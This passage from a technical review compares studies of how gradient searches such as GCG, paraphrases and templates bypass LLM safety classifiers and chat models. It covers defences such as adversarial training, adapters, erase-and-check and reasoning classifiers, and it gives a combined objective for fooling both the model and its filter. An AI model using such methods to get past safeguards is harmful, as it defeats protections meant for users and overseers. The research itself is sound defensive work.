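Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, compared 15 defences on a larger collection and trained some of the classifiers themselves, so they knew which datasets were new to those models. One was a fine-tuned DeBERTa, from the same family as Prompt Guard. On test prompts from the datasets used in training, it caught 96.3 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged about 0.4 percent of harmless prompts (calculated from the published figures). On other datasets, it caught 91.0 percent and wrongly flagged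 about 2.9 percent. A much simpler classifier, based only on which words appeared in a prompt, caught 61.8 percent of attacks from familiar datasets and 39.6 percent from new ones.

Llama Guard 2 caught 73.3 percent of attacks in the first collection and 49.7 percent in the second. Zizzo and colleagues had not trained it on either collection, so the drop shows that the second was harder for it, not that it failed to generalize from the first.

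Their DeBERTa also compared well with the defences based on large language models, which need far more computation. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that public datasets may cover jailbreaks well enough for a simple classifier to suffice, or may be too narrow to reveal the advantage of a larger one.

A classifier can generalize well and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 96 of the 100 harmful text prompts in Meta's test, but a short added string hid most of them. Training on more varied examples can help a classifier recognize more kinds of harmful prompt without making it any harder to fool by gradient search.

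### Do classifiers keep the base model's fragile features?

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing model, so a safety classifier may keep patterns that the base model learned from ordinary text. Some of those patterns may be fragile features like those Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. The larger Prompt Guard 2 uses the same base model as version 1, mDeBERTa. If mDeBERTa has such features, the new training data and the new loss may not have removed them.

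The attacks on Llama Guard don't show whether it inherited the weakness from its base model, because fragile features learned during fine-tuning would produce the same results. A better experiment would be to make adversarial inputs using the base model and try them on several safety classifiers. If they worked much better on classifiers built from that model than on equally accurate ones built from another, the base model would be a likely source of the weakness.

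In a possibly related finding, Young reports that two of his ten classifiers sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of labelling it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6 percent of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1 percent. He suspects that some prompts bring back the behaviour of the chat models these classifiers were fine-tuned from, but he did not test this. If he is right, fine-tuning left some of the base model's behaviour in place, but that wouldn't show that particular fragile features survived. Prompt Guard can't fail this way because it outputs only labels.

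### Do attacks on the language model also fool the classifier?

An attacker who wants harmful answers may attack only the protected LLM and hope the same prompt also gets past the safety classifier. Adversarial images often transfer between similar networks, so a Llama Guard model that protects a Llama chat model might be at particular risk.

As part of a comparison of guardrails in *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used GCG to attack the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with strings added to 100 harmful requests. They then gave the resulting prompts to safety classifiers. Llama Guard let through 39 percent when it judged the prompts, and Prompt Guard let through 8 percent.

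These figures don't show how much the strings helped, because Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the same requests would have passed without them. For example, if Llama Guard would have missed 35 percent of the plain requests, the strings made little difference. Prompt Guard is not meant to flag plain harmful requests, so the added strings may well have made these prompts easier for it to detect.

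Prompts that worked on the chat model seemed more likely to get past Llama Guard too. Without a guardrail, 13 of the 100 prompts produced a harmful answer, and with Llama Guard checking the prompts, 10 still did. So roughly three-quarters of the successful prompts passed the classifier, compared with 39 percent of all the prompts. This could be a sign of transfer, but the same difference would appear if both models let through the less obviously harmful requests. The numbers are also small, and a chat model's answers can vary from one run to the next.

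With Prompt Guard, none of the 100 prompts produced a harmful answer. This fits Meta's claim in the first model card that complex prompts written to get past an LLM's safety training tend to be easier for Prompt Guard to detect. A role-play script that tells a chat model to forget its rules contains the wording that Prompt Guard was trained to recognize. Wang and colleagues also tried 1,000 jailbreaks that people had written and shared online, and Prompt Guard caught all of them.

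The claim doesn't hold for every kind of attack. Prompt Guard let through at least 94 percent of the prompts from five other methods, most of which disguise a harmful request or spread it over several messages. Many of those prompts are benign by Meta's current definition, because they never explicitly try to override the model's instructions. Prompt Guard wasn't designed to detect such prompts, so they need not exploit any fragile feature to get past it.

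## What makes a safety classifier harder to fool?

Several changes in training help safety classifiers catch more of the attacks in researchers' test sets. In most of these tests, the attacks were not designed for the improved classifier, or it is unclear whether they were, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. The clearest exception is a method that checks shortened versions of each prompt, which has a mathematical guarantee that covers only added strings of limited length.

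### Training on attacked prompts

Adversarial training on text is slow, partly because GCG can take more than a minute to make one string. In *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024) looked for a faster substitute. Their classifier, Adversarial Prompt Shield, uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with 66 million parameters. They trained one version on texts with random strings added, each of which took less than 0.1 seconds to make. For another version, they also used strings made with a single gradient step on a chat model. That step replaces every token in the string at once and takes about 2 seconds, compared with 61 to 102 seconds for full GCG.

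Without this training, even random strings cut the classifier's F1 score on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, from 92.2 to 42.6. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Both trained versions scored 100 on AdvBench with and without random strings, and adding the strings hardly changed their average score over all test sets.

Kim and colleagues then used GCG to attack three chat models, which gave harmful answers to 25 to 45 percent of the attacked prompts. When the classifier trained on random strings screened the prompts first, the rate fell to at most 1.9 percent. The version trained on one-step strings reduced it to zero.

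The GCG strings in this test targeted the chat models, not the classifier. They may have been little more than noise to the classifier, which had learned to ignore noise. When Howe and colleagues aimed GCG at the classifier itself, training on random strings helped much less. The classifier may also have learned to flag the one-step strings themselves, because Kim and colleagues added them only to AdvBench prompts, all of which are harmful. The GCG test couldn't reveal this because it contained no harmless prompts.

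### Cleaning up the embeddings

*Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added small trainable parts to Llama Guard and left its original weights unchanged. To decide where to put them, the researchers compared the model's internal values for original and attacked texts. The two groups already differed at the embedding layer and were further apart at layer 32, the last. The researchers also estimated provisional probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at every layer. These looked the same for both groups up to layer 27, then diverged sharply over the final five layers. The model also gave less weight to the key words in attacked texts.

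Lv and colleagues concluded that a defence should begin at the embeddings, because the disturbance starts there and then grows. This is plausible, but any rewording changes the embeddings, whether or not it fools the model. Comparing adversarial edits with equally large edits that leave the model's label unchanged would give better evidence.

Their main addition is an adapter, a small network placed just after the embedding layer. It replaces each embedding $x$ with

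$$\tilde{x} = x + \gamma\, W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x)$$

$W_1$ compresses the 4,096 numbers of the embedding to 512, and $W_2$ expands them again into a correction. The factor $\gamma$ starts close to zero, so the classifier at first behaves as it did before, and training sets how much correction to apply. In every fifth layer, a second component adjusts how much weight the model gives to each token. A third smooths rapid variation in the first few layers. Together, the three components add less than 0.1 percent to the number of parameters and about 2 percent to the running time.

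The researchers trained these parts on only 600 examples, half clean and half altered by attacks that added strings, substituted words or rewrote sentences. They then tested Llama Guard 3 8B against 12 attacks on three datasets. The table shows its accuracy on clean texts and under two of the attacks, GCG and the synonym attack TextFooler.

| Dataset | GCG, before | GCG, after | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | Clean, before | Clean, after |
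|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 18% | 98% | 0% | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| XSTest | 12% | 90% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 25% | 100% | 33% | 88% | 100% | 92% |

Accuracy remained lowest on rewritten sentences, at 73 and 66 percent under two such attacks on AdvBench. In a separate comparison on BeaverTails, the embedding adapter alone reached 72 percent under GCG, and adding the attention component in every fifth layer raised this to 94 percent.

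### Would the gain survive a new attack?

Each figure in the table comes from 100 examples, so a score of 90 percent is consistent with a true rate of roughly 83 to 94 percent. That is precise enough to show a large gain on these examples.

The clean scores are harder to interpret because of how Lv and colleagues chose the labels. They accepted a label only when Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human check all agreed. This excludes every text that Llama Guard 3 gets wrong, so the model was bound to score 100 percent before the change. The 8-point loss is real for texts the model used to get right. But the adapter might also correct some of the model's ordinary mistakes, and a test set without those mistakes can't show that.

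The training and test examples came from the same three datasets and the same broad families of attack, so the results don't show how Gamma-Guard would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack. Howe and colleagues' classifiers, trained on strings at the end of a text, remained vulnerable to strings at the beginning.

The researchers don't say whether they rebuilt the attacks after adding the adapter, which is the most important question. If they reused texts made to fool the original Llama Guard, the adapted model could score well just because it differs from the original. Film reviews that TextFooler altered to fool one model often failed to fool other models, even though those models had no defence.

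The adapter's design also gives an attacker somewhere to look. Suppose an attack adds a small disturbance $e$ to an embedding. To a first approximation, the adapter passes on

$$e + \gamma J e$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of its correction. The adapter removes the disturbance only if $\gamma J e$ is close to $-e$. But every correction passes through 512 numbers, while an embedding has 4,096. In at least 3,584 independent directions, $Je$ is zero and the disturbance gets through unchanged. Real tokens may not offer useful steps in those directions, and the other two components might still help. Only a new attack on the complete system, with access to its gradients, would settle the matter.

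### The same answer for every wording

Llama Guard 3 8B can change its label when a text is paraphrased, so it doesn't judge meaning alone. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) collected responses that the classifier confidently labelled unsafe and found that half had at least one paraphrase it labelled safe.

Their remedy needs no human labels:

1. A language model paraphrases each response and discards versions that seem to have a different meaning.
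2. The safety classifier gives each remaining version a probability of being safe.
3. The developer computes one target from these probabilities.
4. Training moves the score of every version towards the target.

Pinneri and Louizos set a low training target when a few versions score unusually high, and a high target when a few score unusually low. Suppose five versions score 0.40, 0.42, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.98. Using their mean, 0.55, as the target would train the classifier to call all five safe because of one very high score. Pinneri and Louizos would use 0.42, the 25th percentile, so all five would count as unsafe.

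They trained six classifiers in this way. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the average share of responses with a label-changing paraphrase fell from 44.5 to 24.7 percent, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 72.5 to 74.5 percent. The share also fell for the other five, and only one of them lost accuracy, by 0.1 points. Accuracy matters here because a classifier that labels everything safe would never change its label. Using the mean as the target often produced even fewer label changes, but it lowered accuracy by making the classifiers more permissive.

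The researchers also tried styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Label changes became rarer in all six models for responses that the classifiers confidently labelled unsafe, but more common in three models for responses labelled safe. Llama Guard 3 8B changed its label for 10.0 percent of the responses labelled safe, up from 6.5 percent, which means more false alarms on oddly worded text.

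Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. The model that filtered them was right about only 64 percent of the pairs it accepted as equivalent in a standard set of sentence pairs. A much stricter cutoff raised this to 92 percent but rejected most genuine paraphrases.

Pinneri and Louizos present their method as protection against natural variation in wording, not against attacks. The language model generated its paraphrases without feedback from the classifier, so even if few of them change the label, someone searching for a paraphrase or added string that does might still find one.

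### Reasoning before the verdict

A safety classifier can also write out its reasoning before it decides. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B on 1,000 prompts, each paired with a short analysis written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each analysis covers whether the prompt uses a disguise such as role-play and whether the underlying intent is harmful. The classifier learned to write its own analysis before answering "safe" or "unsafe".

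On WildGuardTest, which contains 754 harmful and 945 harmless prompts, the new classifier caught 92.1 percent of the harmful prompts written in a disguised or adversarial style, up from 51.3 percent for the original. It also wrongly flagged more harmless prompts. The published rates imply that it flagged about 142 of the 945, or 15 percent, compared with about 44 for the original.

Most of the gain came from fine-tuning, not from reasoning. Lin and colleagues trained another version on the same prompts with only the labels.

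| Version | Disguised harmful prompts caught | F1 on all WildGuardTest prompts | JailbreakBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.3% | 0.770 | 89.7% |
| Asked to reason, no fine-tuning | 48.7% | 0.761 | 89.7% |
| Fine-tuned on labels | 84.5% | 0.860 | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuned on analyses and labels | 92.1% | 0.842 | 98.2% |

Compared with label-only training, reasoning caught another 7.6 percent of the disguised harmful prompts, but the share of flagged disguised prompts that were actually harmful fell from 78.9 to 71.0 percent. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

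Reasoning also takes time. Lin and colleagues call the extra 50 to 100 tokens negligible compared with what the model generates anyway. But Llama Guard usually answers in only a few tokens, so adding reasoning makes its output many times longer.

JailbreakBench includes 100 prompts made with GCG. The original classifier caught 93 of them, and the reasoning version caught 99. These prompts were made to fool Vicuna, a chat model, so they don't measure how well either classifier resists a gradient search aimed at it. A new attack on the reasoning version could target both the analysis and the verdict. Even without such an attack, some of the analyses wrongly described harmful prompts as educational or benign.

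### A guarantee against added strings

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, which runs an ordinary classifier on the full prompt and on versions with tokens removed from the end. If the classifier flags any version, the system blocks the prompt. The method does not try to make the classifier itself more robust.

Let $h(Q)$ be 1 if the classifier flags a text $Q$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Q_{-i}$ be the text without its last $i$ tokens. With at most $d$ tokens removed, the system's answer is

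$$E(Q) = \max_{0 \le i \le d} h(Q_{-i})$$

Suppose an attacker appends a string of $l$ tokens to a harmful prompt $P$, where $l$ is at most $d$. One of the versions the system checks has exactly those $l$ tokens removed, which leaves $P$. So if the classifier flags $P$, the system blocks the attacked prompt. This holds for any such string, even if the attacker used full knowledge of the classifier's weights to find it.

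For strings of up to 20 tokens, the system makes 21 checks, one of the full prompt and 20 of shortened versions.

The guarantee also makes robustness easy to measure. The system catches at least as large a share of attacked prompts as the classifier catches of the original prompts, so researchers can find this lower limit without running an attack. On AdvBench, Kumar and colleagues found a lower limit of 92 percent with Llama 2 as the classifier and 100 percent with a fine-tuned DistilBERT, which they tested on 120 prompts.

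The price is more false alarms, because a harmless prompt now has 21 chances to be flagged. If each check wrongly flags a harmless text with probability $q$, and the checks are independent, the system blocks a harmless prompt with probability

$$1-(1-q)^{21}$$

This is about 2 percent when $q$ is 0.1 percent, and 19 percent when $q$ is 1 percent. In practice, the shortened versions resemble each other, so their errors tend to coincide and the total is lower. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. The system labelled 97 percent of harmless prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98 percent with DistilBERT.

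An attacker can also insert a string in the middle of a prompt. The system then has to try removing every block of up to $d$ tokens. For an attacked prompt of 50 tokens and $d = 20$, that is about 800 checks. If the added tokens may be scattered anywhere, the system has to try every combination, which takes about 18 million checks for six tokens in a text of 50. In tests with DistilBERT, the average time per harmless prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six.

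Kumar and colleagues also tried faster versions without a guarantee. To test them, they adapted GCG to attack their DistilBERT classifier directly, and 12 added tokens reduced its detection rate to zero. Checking a random 30 percent of the shortened prompts brought detection back above 90 percent, even for strings of 20 tokens. This is better evidence than a test with strings made for a chat model, but the attack still targeted the classifier alone. An attack on the whole procedure might produce strings that still work after part of them is removed.

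The full version doesn't have this problem, but its guarantee is only as good as the classifier's ordinary accuracy. An attacker who rewords the harmful request, instead of adding to it, may produce a prompt that the classifier doesn't flag. In Young's tests, Llama Guard 3 8B caught only about 22 percent of harmful prompts as written, so erase-and-check would guarantee no more than that on the same prompts.

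### Broad training data and private weights

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, generates most of the training data for its safety classifiers from written rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution" that lists permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote prompts and answers for each topic. The researchers then translated and paraphrased them, rewrote them with known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent new attacks. They trained one classifier to judge prompts and another to judge the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

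The developers invited 405 people to try to break an early version of their safety classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. The testers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. This version also refused many harmless requests. A later version, which these testers did not try to break, raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to computation. In automated tests, it blocked over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model without classifiers.

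Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could still hide a request in pieces across a long prompt, or get the model to answer in disguised language. They therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. They later put a screen in front of it to save computation. In the final system, the screen is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the protected model's own internal values. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so one odd token doesn't raise an alarm. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

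The table compares four systems. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if, on more than five of eight questions, it gets at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
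| Smaller classifier first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and clear, but the ranking by robustness is uncertain because testers found so few serious vulnerabilities. If the last system were as vulnerable as the third, testers would find about 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about half the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the first system, they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time.

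### What human testers can miss

These results are good evidence that people find the systems hard to break by trial and error, but not that the classifiers would withstand a gradient attack. The testers had no access to the weights, so they couldn't compute which changes to a prompt would lower the classifier's score. People also tend to try strategies that make sense to them, while GCG can find strings that nobody would think of writing. One GCG run of the length that Kim and colleagues allowed can evaluate 128,000 candidate strings, about two-thirds as many as all the attempts on Anthropic's final system, and it uses the gradient to guide the search at every step.

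When human testers fail to fool a safety classifier, this shows that successful attacks are hard to stumble upon, but it doesn't rule them out. Human testers are far more purposeful than random noise, but the same limitation applies to the finding that noise almost never fooled the digit classifier of Szegedy and colleagues.

Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort. This suggests that a more determined search can succeed.

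Llama Guard was hard to fool when it judged responses because it mostly ignored the attacker's prompt. A classifier that uses the prompt to interpret a response can recognize disguised language, but an adversarial string in the prompt may then have more influence on its verdict. Human testers would be unlikely to find such a string by hand.

Private weights give a deployed system some protection, but only while they stay private. They don't make the classifier's scores less sensitive to small changes in the input. To measure that sensitivity, someone with the weights has to run the gradient attack, as Meta did with Llama Guard 3 Vision.

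## Is a safety classifier more or less exposed than the language model it protects?

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. When an attacker with full access to the weights used GCG against a safety classifier and an LLM together, four classifiers missed 78 to 100 percent of harmful prompts. GCG got no harmful answers from the same LLM when used against it alone. The classifiers therefore look far more exposed, but the test covered only 50 prompts and one LLM, and GCG succeeds much more often against some other LLMs. Which model is weaker also depends on how a developer deploys the two, especially on which model's weights are public.

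### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison would attack both models with the same harmful requests, access to weights, limit on added tokens and amount of computation. Using the same number of search steps wouldn't equalize computation, because a step on a small classifier takes far less than a step on a large LLM. The success rate should count only requests that the model under attack handled correctly beforehand.

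Attack success is harder to define in the same way for both systems. A classifier that screens prompts fails when an attack flips its label from "unsafe" to "safe". An LLM fails only if it gives a usable harmful answer or, in a prompt injection, carries out the injected instruction. It can stop refusing and still do no harm, for example if its answer is vague or wrong. Researchers could count every switch from refusing to complying, which resembles a flipped label. They could instead count only usable harmful answers that reach the user, but then a classifier could never fail by itself, because it doesn't write answers.

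No published study seems to meet all these conditions, although one may exist. Tests of classifiers often use strings made for another model, so they measure only how well attacks transfer from that model. Zizzo and colleagues, for example, used GCG strings computed against Vicuna 13B.

### How often do attacks on language models succeed?

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked ten LLMs in three ways and measured the attacker's effort in arithmetic operations. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations. In each GCG step, the attacker tries out 128 candidate strings and computes one gradient, which the researchers count as three more runs. A step therefore takes about

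$$(128 + 3) \times 2NL$$

operations. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens, that is about 183 trillion. To try a ready-made jailbreak template, the attacker needs only one answer from the model, which takes about 3.5 trillion operations for 250 tokens. Both attacks also need another LLM to judge the answer.

The table shows results for 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, with up to ten steps or attempts per request. Computation is the average number of operations per request, in trillions, at which the attack first succeeded on half the requests. Tulu 3 is a family of open models that includes a copy from each stage of training.

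| Model | GCG success | GCG computation for 50% | Template success | Template computation for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 99% | 20 | 99% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 81% | 174 | 98% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 73% | 400 | 94% | 23 |
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 100% | 59 | 100% | 9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 31% | not reached | 50% | 52 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 52% | 521 | 67% | 41 |
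| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 54% | 504 | 90% | 26 |

Increasing model size helped much less against templates than against GCG. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the computation that templates needed for a 50 percent success rate rose only 2.8-fold. On the largest model, templates needed about 6 percent of the computation that GCG needed to reach that rate, so an attacker who wants to save computation would choose templates.

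Tulu 3 was most robust after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Its developers then trained it to give answers that people prefer, and finally trained it on tasks with checkable answers. These two stages raised the success rate of GCG from 31 to 54 percent and of templates from 50 to 90 percent.

Lee and colleagues found even larger differences between LLMs of similar size. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B gave no harmful answers to the 50 prompts made with GCG for each model, while Gemma-7B gave 27 and Mistral-7B gave 32.

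In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four versions of Llama-3.1-8B that differ in how they separate the user's instructions from outside text. The researchers tested each version against prompt injection, using 208 texts that contained an injected instruction to print the word "Hacked". They counted an attack as successful if that word appeared in the output.

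| How the model separates instructions from outside text | GCG success | Success of the best ready-made template |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text separators | 63.9% | 94.2% |
| Special separators | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| Special separators, and a marker on each token for its role | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| The same, with markers that also depend on context | 37.0% | 38.0% |

The template beat GCG in every row, though by only two cases in the last. This is odd, because GCG uses the model's weights and the template doesn't. Athalye and colleagues treat the same pattern as a sign that a gradient search isn't working properly, so a better search would probably succeed more often than GCG did here.

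### Why these rates don't match those for classifiers

GCG's success rates of 73 percent against Qwen2.5-7B and 71 percent against Llama Guard 3 Vision on text prompts are not directly comparable, because they are defined differently. For Qwen, Ehghaghi and colleagues count every harmful request, including any that the model would have answered without an attack. The definition used for classifiers counts only requests that were blocked before the attack. Suppose an LLM answers 40 of 100 harmful requests without an attack, and the same 40 plus 33 others after one. The success rate is 73 percent by the first definition, but 55 percent by the second, because the attack succeeded on 33 of the 60 requests that the LLM had refused.

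Their GCG search also ran for only ten steps, and a longer one would probably succeed more often. The success rate also depends on the mix of requests. For one safety-trained model, the computation that templates needed to reach a 50 percent success rate varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment and cybercrime at the extremes. Two tests with different mixes could therefore give quite different rates for the same model.

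The injection figures have another problem. Unlike a classifier's label, a model's output needs interpretation, because the model can print "Hacked" without obeying the injected instruction. In a separate test with 372 injected instructions, counting the word gave a success rate of 45 percent for a model with context-dependent markers. Ma and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model had never fully carried out the instruction. In most of the suspect cases it had treated the instruction as data, which they still classed as unsafe.

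### An attack on both at once

Lee and colleagues extended GCG to search for 20-token strings that both make Llama-3-8B-Instruct begin a harmful answer and lower a safety classifier's harmfulness score. They ran the search for 200 steps on each of 50 harmful prompts. They compared four classifiers with LADE, a detector they designed that has no neural network of its own. LADE takes the probabilities that the protected LLM assigns to 500 possible first tokens of its answer, and flags the prompt if they are close to those for known harmful prompts.

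| Detector | Parameters | Flagged when GCG targets the LLM alone | Flagged when GCG targets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 86 million | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | none of its own | 100% | 48% |

Three of the classifiers flagged at most one of the 50 prompts, even though every string also had to work on the LLM. Testing a classifier with strings made only for the LLM can be very misleading. Llama Guard 3 flagged all of those strings (middle column) but almost none of the strings made for both models.

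The comparison with the LLM is less secure. The finding that the LLM gave no harmful answers comes from a separate test, which may have used a different number of search steps. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the LLM gave a harmful answer under the combined attack, so it isn't clear whether strings that fooled the classifier still worked on the LLM. The percentages in the middle column also can't come from 50 prompts. They fit 300, perhaps 50 for each of the six LLMs in the paper, so the last two columns may describe different sets of prompts. None of these problems could explain a drop from 92 or 100 percent to almost nothing, but they make it uncertain how much weaker the classifiers are than the LLM. The gap would be much smaller for Mistral-7B, which gave harmful answers to 32 of 50 GCG prompts.

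### Why a classifier might be more exposed

Safety classifiers are often much smaller than the LLMs they protect. Size explained little about robustness in the test by Lee and colleagues, although Bubeck and Sellke's law suggests that small networks are more fragile. The detection rate fell to zero for both the smallest and the largest of the four classifiers, and the most robust had 7 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues likewise found that size alone didn't reliably make a classifier robust.

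A small classifier takes less computation to attack than an LLM. By the formula above, a GCG step on a prompt of 100 tokens takes about 2.3 trillion operations for the 86 million parameters in Prompt Guard's main layers, and about 210 trillion for an LLM with 8 billion. The attacker can therefore take 93 steps on the classifier with the computation needed for one on the LLM. He also doesn't have to generate an answer and have it judged, because the classifier's score shows immediately whether the string worked. The size advantage largely disappears with Llama Guard, which may be as large as the LLM it protects.

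It may also matter that a classifier's decision depends on a single score, whose gradient the attacker can compute directly. Against an LLM, GCG has to use a substitute goal. It raises the probability that the answer opens with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", but the rest may still turn into a refusal. Suppose a string produces the desired opening 90 percent of the time, and the LLM then has a 2 percent chance of breaking off at each of 20 sentences. The probability of a complete answer is

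$$0.9 \times 0.98^{20} \approx 0.60$$

However, an LLM's refusal may also depend on something close to a single score. LADE distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts with 96.6 percent accuracy when it uses the probabilities for the first token of the answer, but with 84.5 percent accuracy when it uses those for the third. Lee and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If that is right, an attacker who gets the LLM past its opening words has already overcome most of its protection, and the example's 2 percent chance that the LLM breaks off its answer is too high.

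Prompt Guard and Llama Guard have public weights, but this makes the classifier more exposed than the LLM only if the LLM's weights are private. Llama chat models, which Llama Guard can protect, also have public weights.

Once a developer has published a classifier, attackers can also keep working on the same version until a new one replaces it, but updating a filter is easier than retraining an LLM. Lee and colleagues took prompts from one automated attack that had evaded LADE and added them to its reference examples, which required no retraining. Detection of other prompts from that attack rose from 42 to 93.5 percent, while false alarms rose from 2.2 to 5.4 percent. When the researchers reran the combined GCG attack, this time designed for the updated detector, the detector flagged 48 percent of the prompts, compared with 24 percent for the old version. The update helped even against an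 attack adapted to it, but about half the attacks still succeeded.

### Why a classifier might be less exposed

A classifier has one task, so its developer can train it hard against attacks without having to preserve a chatbot's other abilities. Such training worked well against GCG in experiments by Howe and colleagues. An LLM's developer has a harder job, since in the Tulu 3 results later training for other purposes undid part of the protection. The combined attack defeated the four classifiers almost completely, but it therefore might not defeat a classifier trained repeatedly on attacks against itself.

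Recognizing harmful text is still a much broader task than recognizing spam or digits. In tests by Young, Qwen3Guard-8B caught a far smaller share of harmful prompts when they were newly written. Intensive training helps most if the training prompts resemble those attackers will send. Even a very narrow task doesn't guarantee robustness, since classifiers that only had to tell a 3 from a 7 were easy to fool.

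A company can also keep its classifier's weights private, even if it uses an open LLM. To estimate how well attacks would transfer, Ehghaghi and colleagues treated the LLM Qwen3-8B as if its weights were private. Strings made on an open model got it to give harmful answers to 15 percent of requests, and more computation on the open model hardly raised this. (The open model is Qwen2.5-0.5B in the paper's results but a version of Tulu 3 in its description of the experiment.) GCG used directly on the smaller Qwen3-4B succeeded on 36 percent. Because Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B are different models, the gap is only a rough guide to how much secrecy helps. Secrecy would presumably help a classifier too, but it helps an LLM in the same way, so it gives the classifier an advantage only when the LLM is open.

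The best evidence that a safety classifier can be less exposed than the model it protects comes from Llama Guard 3 Vision. GCG strings in the prompt rarely kept it from flagging a harmful response, because the attacker doesn't write the response. Prompt Guard doesn't have this advantage when it screens a chatbot's input, because the attacker may have written all of that text.

### What if an attack has to get past both?

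For anyone who relies on the system, the important question is how often an attack gets past both models. *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* (2023) uses this standard, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier passes the prompt and the LLM doesn't refuse. If a share $a$ of attempts would get past the classifier and a share $b$ would get past the LLM, the share that gets past both lies between

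$$\max(0,\ a + b - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(a, b)$$

Suppose 70 of 100 attempts get past the classifier and 50 get past the LLM. If the 30 attempts that the classifier stops are all among the 50 that fool the LLM, 20 get past both. If the classifier stops only attempts that the LLM would have refused anyway, all 50 get past both. If the two outcomes are independent, 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35 get past both.

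If the LLM stays the same, adding even a fragile classifier can't let more harmful answers through, because every successful attempt still has to get past the LLM. But suppose the developer relaxes the LLM's safety training because there is now a filter in front of it. If 80 of the 100 attempts now get past the LLM instead of 50, and 70 get past the classifier, at least 50 get past both, or 56 if the outcomes are independent. The filtered system is then at best as safe as the original LLM was without a filter.

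A classifier helps most when the LLM refuses few harmful requests. If 95 of 100 attempts get past the LLM, a classifier that stops 30 of the 100 prevents at least 25 harmful answers, because the LLM would have refused at most 5 of those 30. *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* reports that a classifier helped considerably more with LLMs that had not undergone extensive safety training.

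How often a language model and its safety classifier fail together depends partly on the attack. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that prompts made by attacking one LLM also got past various safety classifiers about 82 percent of the time on average, which suggests that both can often fail together.

An attacker who optimizes against both models can make them coincide on purpose. The search for a string $s$ then has a combined goal, which one can write as

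$$\min_s \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{LLM}}(s) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}}(s)$$

The first term is low when the LLM is likely to begin a harmful answer, and the second is low when the classifier is likely to label the prompt safe. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. A search that targets only the LLM may stop at a string that the classifier flags, while the combined search continues until it finds a string that fools both.

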